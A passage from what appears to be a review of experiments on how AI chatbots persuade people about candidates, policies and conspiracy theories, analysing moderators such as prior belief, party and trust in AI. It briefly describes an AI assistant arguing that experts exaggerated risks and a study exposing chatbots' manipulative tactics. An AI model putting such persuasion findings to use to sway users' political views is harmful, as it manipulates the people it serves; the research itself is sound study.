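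In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved the other side's supporters by up to 10 points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). The whole gap between opposing AIs in those countries was about the same size, so a candidate's own supporters again seem to have contributed little. The article also quotes David Rand, a senior author, as saying that roughly one in ten respondents there switched their vote. That share is close to the gap between opposing AIs for the two Canadian candidates, which was 8 to 10 percentage points. The gain for the AI's own candidate was smaller when measured from participants' first answers, at 5.0 percentage points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre under the standard instructions.

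Talking with an AI sometimes made a candidate's supporters more likely to vote. In Poland, Trzaskowski supporters who talked with the AI supporting him ended up 4.4 points more likely to vote than those who talked with the AI supporting Nawrocki (confidence interval 1.0 to 7.8). The AIs supporting Nawrocki and the two Canadian candidates had no detectable effect on whether their own candidates' supporters intended to vote.

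About 34 per cent of the American effect on candidate preference, or roughly 1 point of the original 2.9, remained after 41 days, according to a referee's summary in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. This figure covers the whole sample, so it does not show whether opponents, who seem to have moved most at first, also kept more of the change.

A much larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which Vargiu and Nai discuss alongside the election trials, also found that opponents moved more. It covered 707 political issues and nearly 77,000 participants. The researchers estimated that their most persuasive configuration could shift opinions by 16 points on average and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. The average would therefore understate the effect on the people a persuader most needs to convince. Opponents also had more room to move toward the AI's position, so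 their larger shift does not show that they found the arguments more convincing than supporters did.

### Arguments for one side only

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 4,829 Americans. The experiments took place in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and tested short messages written by the early models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The first was about a public smoking ban, the second about an assault weapons ban, and the third about four other policies, such as a carbon tax and paid parental leave. Participants rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after reading either a message in favour of the policy or a neutral text on an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing.

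The AI messages raised support by 3.6 points for the smoking ban, 1.8 for the assault weapons ban and 3.2 for the policies in the third experiment. In the first two experiments, other participants read messages written by ordinary people, which raised support by 3.4 points for the smoking ban and 2.4 for the assault weapons ban.

Bai and colleagues combined the first two experiments to look for differences by party. They measured party on a 7-point scale, recoded to run from 0 (strong Democrat) to 1 (strong Republican). The interaction between party and the AI messages was −5.2 points (confidence interval −8.2 to −2.2), so the effect was about 5 points smaller among strong Republicans than among strong Democrats. The average effect was about 2.5 points. If the typical participant was near the middle of the party scale, the effect would be roughly 5 points on strong Democrats and none on strong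 Republicans.

The interaction for human-written messages was similar, at −3.9 points (−7.0 to −0.9), so this party difference is not specific to AI. Distrust of AI is also unlikely to explain it, because about 94 per cent of the people who read AI messages in the second experiment thought a human had written them.

However, every message argued in favour of a policy, so the experiments did not separate the effect of party from that of the argument's direction. Democrats may be easier to persuade in general, or they may respond better to arguments for restrictions on guns and smoking. In advertising experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, pro-Democratic advertisements moved Democrats more than Republicans, while pro-Republican ones did not, which gives some support to the second explanation. To test it here, researchers would have needed to show some participants arguments against the bans.

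The effect of the AI messages also grew with prior support for the policy, by 0.05 points for each additional point of support, so someone who began at 80 would move about 3 points further than someone who began at 20. A ceiling effect would have produced the opposite pattern. The corresponding interaction for human-written messages was zero (confidence interval −0.03 to 0.03). This difference is hard to explain, because nearly all readers believed both kinds of message came from people. These analyses were exploratory, so the difference needs replication.

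Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, found the opposite pattern with a conversation instead of a written message. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 2,877 Americans either to talk with GPT-4o about transgender rights for about six exchanges or to have no conversation. The model argued for these rights and tried to appeal to moral values that participants had rated as important in an earlier questionnaire.

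The conversation raised warmth toward transgender people by 3.9 to 5.2 points on a 0–100 scale, depending on the statistical adjustments. The effect was 0.054 points smaller for each additional point of initial warmth, so someone who began 50 points warmer than another participant would gain about 2.7 points less. Crabtree and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect. Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain it, because the comparison group answered the same questions without having a conversation.

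The two trials of liberal arguments found opposite interactions with prior attitude, but they differed in subject, format and the kind of attitude they measured. Both research teams describe their searches for moderators as exploratory. Neither result is a good basis for a general rule about whether AI moves supporters or opponents more.

Gains on an index of support for equal rights and legal protections also varied with moral values. They were smaller among people who attached more importance to purity, loyalty and authority, which tend to matter more to conservatives. These people may have resisted the message, but they may also have received less suitable arguments. Although the researchers had instructed the model to match each person's values, it emphasised fairness most in about nine out of ten conversations. In 16 per cent of conversations, the two values it emphasised most included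 neither of the participant's top two.

Among people who talked with the model, warmth rose 4.8 points more when the top two values matched completely than when neither matched. The researchers did not randomly assign how well the arguments matched, so this association may have other causes. It still suggests that a persuader that adapted better to conservative values might narrow the difference between groups. Because everyone received arguments for the same side, the trial cannot show whether conservatives would have been equally hard to move in the other direction.

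People's reactions to the topic may also have affected who finished the survey. About 12 per cent of those assigned to the conversation dropped out, compared with 1.5 per cent of the comparison group. If mainly people who disliked the topic quit, the remaining participants would look warmer even without any persuasion. Adjusting for initial warmth and other characteristics left an effect of about 4 points, but it could be as low as −2 under worst-case assumptions about the dropouts. A week later, the adjusted estimates were below 2 points and could have been due to chance. More conservative participants seemed to keep less of the gain.

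### Arguments against the participant's own position

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) report two experiments from May 2024. One covered immigration, with 1,862 Americans, and the other covered controversial topics and teachers' political views in school classrooms, with 1,819. Participants first answered three questions about the policy. GPT-4 then argued for a more liberal position to people with conservative views and for a more conservative position to people with liberal views, so nobody with an opinion received an argument they already agreed with.

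The researchers compared four approaches: a generic message, a message tailored to the participant, a six-turn debate, and a six-turn "motivational interview" that encouraged people to find their own reasons to change. Participants moved toward the AI's position by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points more than comparison groups who read a message or had a conversation about board games, except that the motivational interview on immigration had no significant effect.

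These results are strong evidence that opposing arguments do not, on average, cause backlash. They also avoid the drift problem in the US election trial, because people in the comparison groups had the same opportunity to drift from their first answers. On immigration, though, participants who moved closer to the other side's position did not come to see its supporters as more reasonable or worthy of respect.

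Argyle and colleagues also split the results by prior position, and the four approaches worked about equally well within each group. But the AI was more successful at moving liberals to the right on schools than on immigration. The researchers say their design cannot explain such differences, which could arise because the AI had better arguments on one topic or because liberals held firmer views on the other. The liberal groups in the schools experiment were also small, with 49 to 68 participants per approach, compared with 158 to 166 in the conservative groups.

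Conservatives encountered only liberal arguments, and liberals encountered only conservative ones. Because prior position determined the direction of the argument, even a large difference between the groups would not show which side was easier to persuade. The experiments also cannot show whether people resist opposing arguments more than arguments for their own side, because no one with a prior position encountered the latter.

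The schools experiment randomly assigned participants who started out neutral to arguments for one side or the other. In the immigration experiment, a programming error gave all the neutral participants arguments for more immigration.

### Topics on which people hold strong opinions

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) examined whether AI persuades less on topics where opinions are generally strong. In the study, 900 Americans debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a topic and a side, regardless of the participant's own views. In some debates, the opponent received personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation.

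The 30 topics fell into three groups according to how strongly a separate sample of 60 people felt about them. This measures the topic, not the participant, so someone with no view on a topic still counted as debating one with high opinion strength if the sample felt strongly about it.

GPT-4 with personal details was more persuasive than human opponents without them. The odds that a participant would finish in greater agreement with the opponent's side were 81 per cent higher (confidence interval 26 to 161). This advantage was statistically significant for topics with low and medium opinion strength, but not for topics with high opinion strength, where it was 64 per cent (−15 to 216).

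The experiment does not establish whether opinion strength changes the AI's advantage. The interval for the strong-opinion topics is wide and includes the overall figure of 81 per cent. Salvi and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each group of topics, with only 50 debates per condition in each, and finding a significant result in one group but not in another does not establish that the groups differ.

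Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the study compared GPT-4 with human debaters. If both became less persuasive on controversial topics, GPT-4's advantage over humans could stay the same while its own effect fell.

Participants in every condition except personalised AI tended to move away from their opponent's side and toward the side they had just spent several minutes defending. Salvi and colleagues call this a backfire reaction, but participants may have persuaded themselves. Because the researchers assigned sides at random, this movement is not evidence that people's original opinions hardened when challenged.

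### Both parties and both directions

To separate the effect of party from the effect of an argument's direction, researchers need to test arguments in both directions on members of both parties and compare the results with a neutral condition. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, with 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. They randomly assigned participants to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them the model might be biased.

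In the first task, participants used the model to learn about two obscure topics, one that conservatives tend to support, such as covenant marriage (which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage), and one that liberals tend to support, such as multifamily housing. Participants gave their opinion before and after the conversation. The table shows the effect of each biased model compared with the neutral one, in log-odds. Positive numbers mean a shift in the conservative direction, and asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

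| Topic and model | Effect on Democrats | Effect on Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative topic, liberal model | −0.85* | −0.79* |
| Conservative topic, conservative model | +0.98* | +0.19 |
| Liberal topic, liberal model | +0.01 | +0.20 |
| Liberal topic, conservative model | +1.44* | +1.42* |

Democrats and Republicans had similar results in three of the four rows. On liberal topics, for example, the conservative model roughly quadrupled the odds of a more conservative shift in both parties. The liberal model had no detectable further effect on these topics, apparently because the neutral model had already moved both parties in a liberal direction.

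The exception is the conservative model on conservative topics, which moved Democrats but not Republicans. Fisher and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect, because Republicans already agreed with the model. They analysed the parties separately and did not test whether the effect differed between them. Judging by the standard errors, the difference could easily be due to chance (p is roughly 0.11).

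In the second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing a budget among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a division, discussed it with the model and then made a final decision. Democrats who talked with the conservative model moved about 8 percentage points of the budget from education and welfare to safety and veterans. Republicans who talked with the liberal model moved about 8 points the other way. These are changes from participants' first proposals, and only four of the eight corresponding comparisons with the neutral model were statistically significant.

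Fisher and colleagues write in their discussion that people shifted even more when the model shared their politics, but their results give little support for this. In the budget task, the largest changes came from models with opposing politics. In the opinion task, models that shared the participant's politics did not consistently produce larger shifts.

Of these trials, this one separates party from direction most clearly, and Democrats and Republicans generally moved the same way. But the opinion task used topics that most people know little about, so participants had weaker priors than they would on abortion or a presidential candidate. With about 50 people per party and model, the experiment could also have missed fairly large differences.

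### Differences between groups

The table gives the results by group and any test of the difference between groups. The effect sizes are not directly comparable across studies because Lin and colleagues compared two opposing AIs, Salvi and colleagues compared AI with human debaters, and the others compared AI with a neutral condition or no conversation.

| Study | Moderator | Effect in each group | Test of the difference |
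|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, United States | Prior preference, one SD toward Harris or Trump | 2.1 and 3.7 points | 0.8 per SD (0.04 to 1.5) |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada | Prior preference, one SD toward Carney or Poilievre | 8.9 and 11.2 points | 1.1 per SD (−1.5 to 3.7) |
| Lin and colleagues, Poland | Prior preference, one SD toward Trzaskowski or Nawrocki | 7.8 and 12.1 points | 2.1 per SD (−1.3 to 5.6) |
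| Bai and colleagues, AI messages | Party | Roughly 5 points for strong Democrats, 0 for strong Republicans | −5.2 (−8.2 to −2.2) |
| Bai and colleagues, human messages | Party | Roughly 5 points for strong Democrats, 1 for strong Republicans | −3.9 (−7.0 to −0.9) |
| Bai and colleagues, AI messages | Prior support for the policy | About 3 points more at 80 than at 20 | 0.05 per point (0.02 to 0.08) |
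| Crabtree and colleagues | Initial warmth | About 2.7 points less for people 50 points warmer | −0.054 per point (p < 0.05) |
| Argyle and colleagues | Prior position | 2.5 to 4 points overall; liberals moved more on schools than on immigration | Design cannot separate position from argument |
| Salvi and colleagues | Opinion strength of the topic | Significant AI advantage for low and medium; 64% higher odds for high, not significant | Separate regressions only |
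| Fisher and colleagues, conservative model on liberal topics | Party | 1.44 for Democrats and 1.42 for Republicans, in log-odds | Separate regressions only |

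## Experiments that correct false beliefs, by strength of belief

Evidence can contradict a belief that NASA faked the moon landings, but not a preference for a candidate, so trials of corrections test more directly whether people with strong priors ignore evidence. Conspiracy theories are a demanding case because, before chatbots, corrections of such beliefs usually had modest effects, which often shrank or disappeared among committed believers. One influential explanation was that these beliefs meet psychological needs, so evidence against them does little to change them.

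Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suggested instead that earlier corrections had not been convincing enough or had not addressed each believer's own reasons. They had a language model talk with each participant and argue against a conspiracy theory that the participant believed. In two experiments, belief fell by about 17 and 13 points more on a 0–100 scale than among people who talked with the model about something else. According to the abstract published with the data, the effect lasted two months and also occurred among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. But the effect on those people could still be much smaller than the effect on everyone else.

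### How the 2026 experiments measured belief

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two further experiments with 2,193 American adults. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and explained why they believed it. A language model summarized their answers in one sentence, and participants rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), which served as the measure of prior attitude. The researchers kept only people who had described a conspiracy belief and rated their sentence at 50 or higher. The average rating was about 81 (SD 15).

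Study 2 had 903 participants. Some had a conversation in which GPT-5.2 argued against their theory, while others received a single message tailored to their belief. A control group talked with the AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs make better companions.

Belief fell by 14.6 points after the full conversation, from 80.5 to 65.9, and by only 1.4 points in the control group, so regression to the mean explains little of the fall. The effect was 13.2 points (confidence interval 10.4 to 16.0) after adjusting for first ratings. Of the people who began above 50, 23 per cent ended below it after the full conversation, compared with 1.5 per cent in the control group.

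About 5 per cent of people dropped out of the full conversation, twice the rate in the control group. Even if nobody who dropped out changed their mind, the effect would be 12.5 points.

### Which parts of the conversation mattered

Study 1, with 1,290 people and the older GPT-4, changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Change to the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
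| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its answers short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the exchange was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Without evidence, the AI still told participants that the theory was false, but relied on analogies, stories and appeals to empathy, such as empathy for the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Study 1 had no unrelated conversation for comparison, but if ratings drifted down as they did in Study 2, the version without facts lowered belief by only about 2.4 points.

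The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points between most versions and the standard one, so the other changes may have had smaller effects that it missed. But taking out the evidence eliminated most of the effect, which contradicts the idea that conspiracy believers in general disregard evidence.

Although belief fell on average, many participants did not lower their ratings. After the conversations that used evidence, 1,058 participants explained why they had or had not found the AI persuasive. Of these, 474 (45 per cent) had kept or raised their rating, so the rest must have lowered theirs by roughly 20 points on average to produce the overall result. Some of the unpersuaded said the AI lacked depth or evidence, and others saw it as biased.

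### Confidence in the theory

Study 2 found little sign that people with stronger prior beliefs were harder to persuade. The effect of the full conversation shrank by 0.9 points for each additional SD of prior belief, with a confidence interval from a decrease of 3.8 points to an increase of 2.0. The estimated effect was 14.1 points for people one SD below the average, who began at about 66, and 12.3 points for people one SD above it, who began at about 96.

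The 2024 experiments used the same procedure and gave similar results, with decreases of 0.6 points per SD (−3.1 to 1.9) and 0.1 (−2.0 to 1.8). Weighting the three estimates by their precision gives a decrease of about 0.4 points per SD (−1.7 to 0.9). The effect therefore seems to weaken little, if at all, among more confident believers, at least on this scale.

By Bayes' rule, a similar drop in points also means that the most confident people responded most strongly. Moving from 66 to 52 requires evidence that is about 1.8 times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true, while a fall of 12 points from about 96 requires a ratio of about 4.4. Slider ratings are not exact probabilities, and an average combines people who moved a long way with people who did not move. Even so, this is the opposite of what we would expect if confident believers gave unwelcome evidence less weight.

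The limit of the scale also restricted measured changes in belief less here than in many political trials. The AI always tried to lower belief, so someone who began at 100 had more room to move than someone who began at 60.

The average effect can be the same for confident and less confident believers even if a smaller share of the confident ones changed their minds, because those who did may have moved further. To check whether this happened, researchers would need to compare the distribution of changes at each level of prior belief, as well as the average.

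### Importance, social support and past counterarguments

Someone may be certain of a theory without caring much about it, so Costello and colleagues also measured several other kinds of attachment to a belief. The table shows how the effect of the full conversation in Study 2 varied with each one. A negative number means that the AI lowered belief less among people who scored higher on that measure.

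| Characteristic | Change in effect per SD | Effect one SD below average | Effect one SD above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the theory | −0.9 (−3.8 to 2.0) | 14.1 | 12.3 |
| Importance to the person's worldview | −2.4 (−5.4 to 0.6) | 15.8 | 11.0 |
| Agreement among friends and family | −1.8 (−4.8 to 1.2) | 14.3 | 10.7 |
| Earlier exposure to counterarguments | −0.7 (−3.5 to 2.1) | 13.8 | 12.4 |
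| Found past counterarguments weak | −3.5 (−6.4 to −0.6) | 16.4 | 9.4 |

The evidence for moderation is strongest for importance. The interval in Study 2 includes zero, but one of the 2024 experiments found a similar decrease in the effect of 3.1 points per SD of importance, with an interval from −5.0 to −1.2. In Study 2, the conversation lowered belief by 9.8 points among people who called the theory very or extremely important to their worldview and by 14.7 points among the rest. Importance therefore probably makes people harder to persuade, but the AI still had a substantial effect on people who considered their theory central.

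Social support for a belief may also make it harder to correct. Among the quarter of participants who reported the most agreement from friends and family, the full conversation lowered belief by 7.3 points, a little over half the average effect. The single message's effect was also smaller when friends and family agreed, by 3.7 points for each SD increase in agreement (−6.5 to −0.8). The results for the two formats did not differ significantly, so they don't establish that social support weakens a message but not a conversation.

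People who said they had already heard many counterarguments, or had discussed the belief with people who disagreed, changed their minds about as much as others. People who already know the AI's arguments might still change their minds less, because these questions measured only how much disagreement people remembered, and what they had heard may have been less specific than the AI's arguments.

Of the priors, participants' judgement of those earlier arguments seemed to matter most. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "The arguments I've heard against this belief were weak or unconvincing". The AI lowered belief by 16.4 points among those whose agreement was one SD below average and by 9.4 points among those one SD above.

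This result is less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because Costello and colleagues tested twelve characteristics in Study 2. Correcting for the number of tests raises the p-value from 0.017 to 0.18. They also chose all these tests after the experiment. Only the difference between women and men remained significant after the correction, and it did not appear in their other experiments.

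If the pattern is real, it could have several causes. Some people may dismiss any evidence against their views. Others may have heard only poor counterarguments, although one might then expect them to respond better to good ones. Others may believe a theory that is closer to the truth, in which case the arguments against it are weaker and the pattern would not reflect resistance to evidence.

People who said they had seriously considered that they might be wrong moved further, by 2.7 points per SD (0.1 to 5.4). This result is also no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In one of the 2024 experiments, people who scored higher on open-minded thinking, a stated willingness to revise beliefs in response to evidence, also moved further, by 3.7 points per SD. But they answered those questions about 12 days after the conversation, so changing their minds might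 have led them to describe themselves as more open-minded, although the treatment and control groups had nearly the same average scores.

The evidence on party is inconclusive. In Study 2, the effect of the full conversation was 4.5 points smaller among Republicans than among Democrats, with an interval from 10.2 points smaller to 1.2 points larger. The single message had nearly the same estimated effect in both parties, with a difference of 0.1 points (−5.2 to 5.3). Participants chose their own theories, so any party difference might come from Republicans and Democrats choosing different ones.

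A belief can also be connected to attitudes that none of these questions measured. In research by ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, people who felt less favourable toward Jews tended to endorse more antisemitic conspiracy theories, though the correlation was modest (−0.24). Two people may therefore be equally sure of such a theory when only one of them dislikes Jews, and a rating of the theory alone would not distinguish them.

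### What these trials could have missed

The analysis excluded people who rated their theory below 50, so it compares only moderate believers with strong ones. Someone who starts at 20 might respond differently. The narrow range of prior beliefs also makes it harder to detect whether the size of the effect depends on prior belief.

At the other end of the range, the sample may also lack the most committed believers. Participants were volunteers from an online survey service, and although they signed up without knowing that the study was about conspiracy theories, such believers may not take these surveys at all. Someone who has built friendships or a career around a theory could also give it the same rating of 100 as a participant who seldom thinks about it.

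Failing to detect an interaction does not prove that everyone responded equally. The interval for prior belief in Study 2 is wide. At its lower end, the effect would fall from about 21 points for someone who began at 50 to 8 points for someone who began at 100. At its upper end, the effect would rise from about 9 points to 16. Combining the three experiments narrows this range, but the effect could still be about 6 points smaller at 100 than at 50.

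Costello and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. For prior belief, it favours no interaction by about ten to one. But the alternative hypothesis assigns a probability of one half to interactions of more than 13 points per SD, which is as large as the average effect. The data can therefore be strong evidence against that hypothesis and still be compatible with a modest interaction.

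### Fact-checks and short AI answers

AI can also correct beliefs that are less entrenched than conspiracy theories. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports randomised trials with 2,858 people in the United Kingdom. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recruited the participants and first recorded their beliefs about four political issues, including immigration. Conversations with AI increased belief in true claims and reduced belief in false ones, but no more than searching the internet did. This fits the finding that conversations about conspiracy theories change beliefs mainly through evidence, since people seem to learn from evidence they find themselves too. These results are averages, so AI could still have worked better for some groups and search for others.

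Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, found that initial belief strength made a clear difference. They showed 304 Americans statements, half of them factual claims, such as where a past Olympic Games took place, and half opinions from an online debating forum. Participants rated each statement from 0 to 100, read a short AI-generated answer or comment, and rated the statement again. They could not choose 50, so they had to lean one way. The AI's answers on factual claims were always correct, and its comments on opinions agreed with the participant half the time.

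The researchers varied how much detail the answers contained and how confident they sounded. More detailed answers moved people about 3.7 points further toward the AI's position. Answers in a neutral tone moved people by 15.6 points on average, compared with 13.2 for very confident answers and 10.6 for hesitant ones.

Wu and colleagues defined belief strength as the distance of a person's first rating from 50. For each additional unit of strength, people moved 3.1 points less toward the AI's position (interval 2.3 to 3.9, calculated from the standard error), and their odds of switching sides were about 59 per cent lower. The unit is presumably one standard deviation, because a 3.1-point difference for every point on the scale would be impossible.

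The estimate of 3.1 points lies within the interval from Costello and colleagues' Study 2, so those two results are compatible. But it is well outside the narrower range from the three conspiracy experiments combined, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### Why the results differ

Part of the difference probably comes from how Wu and colleagues measured change. In the conspiracy trials, the AI always argued against the participant. In the trials of short answers, it often agreed, and a ceiling effect could then make strong beliefs look resistant. Suppose that each answer would move everyone 20 points toward the AI's position if the scale allowed it, and that the AI agrees with people half the time:

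| First rating | Movement when the AI agrees | Movement when the AI disagrees | Average movement toward the AI | Switches sides when the AI disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| 95 | 5 | 20 | 12.5 | No |

The person at 95 appears less open to persuasion on both measures, although both people responded in the same way. The problem would be greater for factual claims, because the AI's answer supported the participant's first judgement 63 per cent of the time.

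As with the yes-or-no measures described earlier, whether people switch sides depends on where they start, even when the AI always disagrees with them. In Study 2 of the conspiracy experiments, 7 of the 12 people who began at exactly 50 ended below it after the full conversation, compared with 23 per cent of those who began higher. A researcher who counted only people who switched sides would find that belief strength matters in these data too.

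Wu and colleagues also had no group that rated the statements twice without seeing an AI answer, so regression to the mean may have affected their results. If extreme ratings drifted toward the middle the second time, this would look like movement away from the AI when the AI had agreed with the person, and like persuasion when it had disagreed. Because the AI agreed somewhat more often than it disagreed, the drift would on balance make people with strong beliefs seem harder to persuade.

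The comparison between types of answer is more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned detail and tone. Detail and tone made a larger difference to people with weak initial beliefs than to people with strong ones. This suggests that some of the moderation is real, although the scale limits could also contribute to the pattern. Wu and colleagues describe the pattern from graphs and do not test it formally.

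Differences between the tasks may explain the rest. In the trials of short answers, a rating of 55 could be a guess about a claim the participant had never considered. In the Bayesian model described earlier, someone unsure of their estimate should revise it substantially after reading one relevant fact. In the conspiracy trials, even people who gave a rating of 55 had named the theory themselves and written reasons for believing it. Weak and strong believers in those trials may therefore have differed less in certainty than their ratings suggest.

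Weak beliefs were also less stable in the trials of short answers. In 19 per cent of trials, participants moved away from the AI's position. Participants with weaker beliefs were more likely to do this, whereas theories of backlash usually predict it among people with strong beliefs. Some participants had misread the AI. When Wu and colleagues measured movement against the position participants thought the AI had taken, the share fell to 12 per cent. Some of the remaining movement may be random variation between two ratings.

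The AI's arguments also differed, because Wu and colleagues prepared the same answers for everyone, some containing only one key fact, while the AI in the conspiracy trials responded to each person's own reasons. The length of the exchange is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Costello and colleagues' single message was also about equally effective at different levels of prior belief, with a change of −1.0 points per SD (−3.8 to 1.8). Tailoring is more plausible, since a generic fact may be enough to correct a guess, but a confident believer may already have an answer to it. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning believers in the same theory to tailored or generic evidence and comparing the effects at each level of confidence.

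## Trust in AI, measured and experimentally changed

People may also discount an argument because it comes from an AI, whatever they already think about the subject. If so, trust in AI, meaning general confidence in AI systems, would be a separate moderator of persuasion. Some researchers ask participants how much they trust AI, then compare a conversation's effects on people who trust it more or less. Others keep the arguments the same and randomly vary what they tell participants about the source, for example that it is an AI or is politically biased.

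As with prior attitudes, measuring trust can show whose views change more but not why, since people who trust AI may also be younger or use chatbots more often. When an experiment uses a cue to change trust, the cue must have caused any difference too large to be due to chance. But a cue can change several beliefs at once, so its effect may not be due to trust.

### People who say they trust AI

The clearest evidence on measured trust comes from the conspiracy trials. Before describing their conspiracy theory, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" from 1 to 7. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 people and found that each step up this scale was associated with a further 2.1-point fall in belief (confidence interval 1.3 to 3.0). On this estimate, the conversation with the AI would lower belief by about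 8.5 points more in someone who chose "agree" than in someone who chose "disagree".

Trust therefore made a larger difference than confidence in the theory, which changed the effect by only about 0.4 points per SD in the same experiments. Costello and colleagues chose the trust test after seeing the data, but the evidence is strong (p < 0.001) and the pattern did not differ detectably across the three experiments.

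The AI still lowered belief by 10.7 points among people one SD below average in trust, so the effect does not depend on unusually high trust in AI. It may be smaller among people who strongly distrust AI, since the effect would shrink by another 2.1 points for each further SD below average if the trend continued. Conspiracy believers did not seem especially distrustful, as their average trust was about the same as that of people who had named no conspiracy theory.

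### Searching many characteristics at once

Lin and colleagues looked for moderators in their election trials with a causal forest, a method that searches many characteristics at once by building many decision trees. To build each tree, the computer tries dividing participants in two at different values of each characteristic and keeps the split where the treatment effects differ most between the two groups.

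Suppose two opposing AIs leave people 10 points apart on average. The gap is 9 points among people over 50 and 11 among younger people, but 6 among people who distrust AI and 14 among those who trust it. The tree splits on trust because the gap differs more by trust than by age, then looks for further splits within each group. Each tree in the forest uses a different random part of the data. To estimate the effect on a particular kind of person, the forest compares treated and untreated participants who often end up in the same final groups as that person.

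Trying enough splits will turn up some that reflect only chance, so Lin and colleagues built the forests with one part of each sample and estimated the effects in the rest. They ranked characteristics by how often the trees split on them, weighting each split by how early it came.

Trust in AI ranked first among the 19 characteristics in the Canadian analysis, where effects were larger among people who trusted AI more. Age ranked first among the 18 in the Polish analysis, where effects were smaller among older people. Both analyses included candidate preference, but it ranked first in neither, which fits the small interactions with prior preference in the main regressions.

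These rankings are exploratory. They order characteristics by importance but don't measure the size of any difference. When characteristics overlap, as trust in AI and everyday use of it do, the model can split on one in place of the other, which can affect how each ranks. The Canadian analysis also included only 766 people, so the top-ranked characteristics may differ between the two countries partly by chance.

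### Two kinds of trust

A single question about trust may combine attitudes that relate to persuasion in opposite ways. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) gave 407 people in the United Kingdom a fictional decision about a flood barrier. Participants read experts' recommendation to set money aside for the project's risks, then talked with an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated those risks. The researchers measured persuasion as the drop in participants' confidence in the experts.

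Afterwards, participants rated their competent trust (confidence in the assistant's ability) and their emotional trust (how comfortable they felt relying on it). With the other kind of trust held constant, persuasion was 0.20 standard deviations (SD) higher for each additional SD of competent trust and 0.20 SD lower for each additional SD of emotional trust.

The two ratings correlated at about 0.77, so people who scored high on one usually scored high on the other. For someone one standard deviation above average on both, the two associations cancel almost exactly. A study with only one general question about trust might have found no relationship with persuasion.

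Because participants rated their trust after the conversation, these results don't show that either kind of trust caused the difference. Someone who found the arguments convincing may have concluded that the assistant was competent. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) shows how much a conversation can change such ratings. It tested an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics, and people who used it rated the AI's good intentions at 3.5 on average, compared with 5.0 in the control group. General trust in AI fell in both groups by the time the researchers had explained the manipulation. To use trust as a moderator, researchers therefore need to measure it before treatment, as Costello and colleagues and Lin and colleagues did.

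### A warning of partisan bias

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly varied what 2,144 Americans learned about the AI. Each participant held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 then argued for the economists' view over three rounds of messages.

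Before the conversation, participants received one of four introductions:

- no information about bias
- a general statement that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed
- a similar warning, with facts and a photograph suggesting that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also favoured that party.

The facts about Altman were true but selective. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

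Agreement with the false belief, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points without a warning, 0.93 after the shorter partisan warning and 0.86 after the longer one. The longer warning reduced this drop by 28 per cent (confidence interval 16 to 40) and the shorter one by 23 per cent (9 to 35). Both warnings differed significantly in effect from the general statement about bias, so the claim that the AI favoured the other party seems to have mattered.

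The longer warning also made complete reversals about a third less common, although most of the average correction remained. Among people who began with strong agreement, 22 per cent of those who saw the longer warning ended with no agreement or switched to the economists' view, compared with 34 per cent of those who saw no warning.

The trial had no control group that held an unrelated conversation, so regression to the mean may account for part of the 1.20-point fall. This does not affect the 0.34-point difference between the groups, but it does change the percentage by which the warning reduced the correction. If regression to the mean accounted for 0.20 points of the fall, the warning would have cut the correction due to the conversation from 1.00 to 0.66 points, or by 34 per cent.

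DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference in the warning's effect between Democrats and Republicans (p = 0.40), or by prior trust in AI, strength of partisanship or dislike of the other party. But the trial was too small to show that the effect was uniform. Judging by the confidence interval for the average effect, the trial had only about an even chance of detecting a party difference as large as that average.

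Participants who saw the longer warning wrote more and argued more with the AI. The researchers measured arguing by having another language model compare pairs of transcripts and pick the more argumentative participant. They found little evidence that the warning made people disengage or dismiss the AI's arguments without answering them. This pattern fits motivated reasoning, but participants might also have questioned the AI more closely simply because they suspected its case was slanted.

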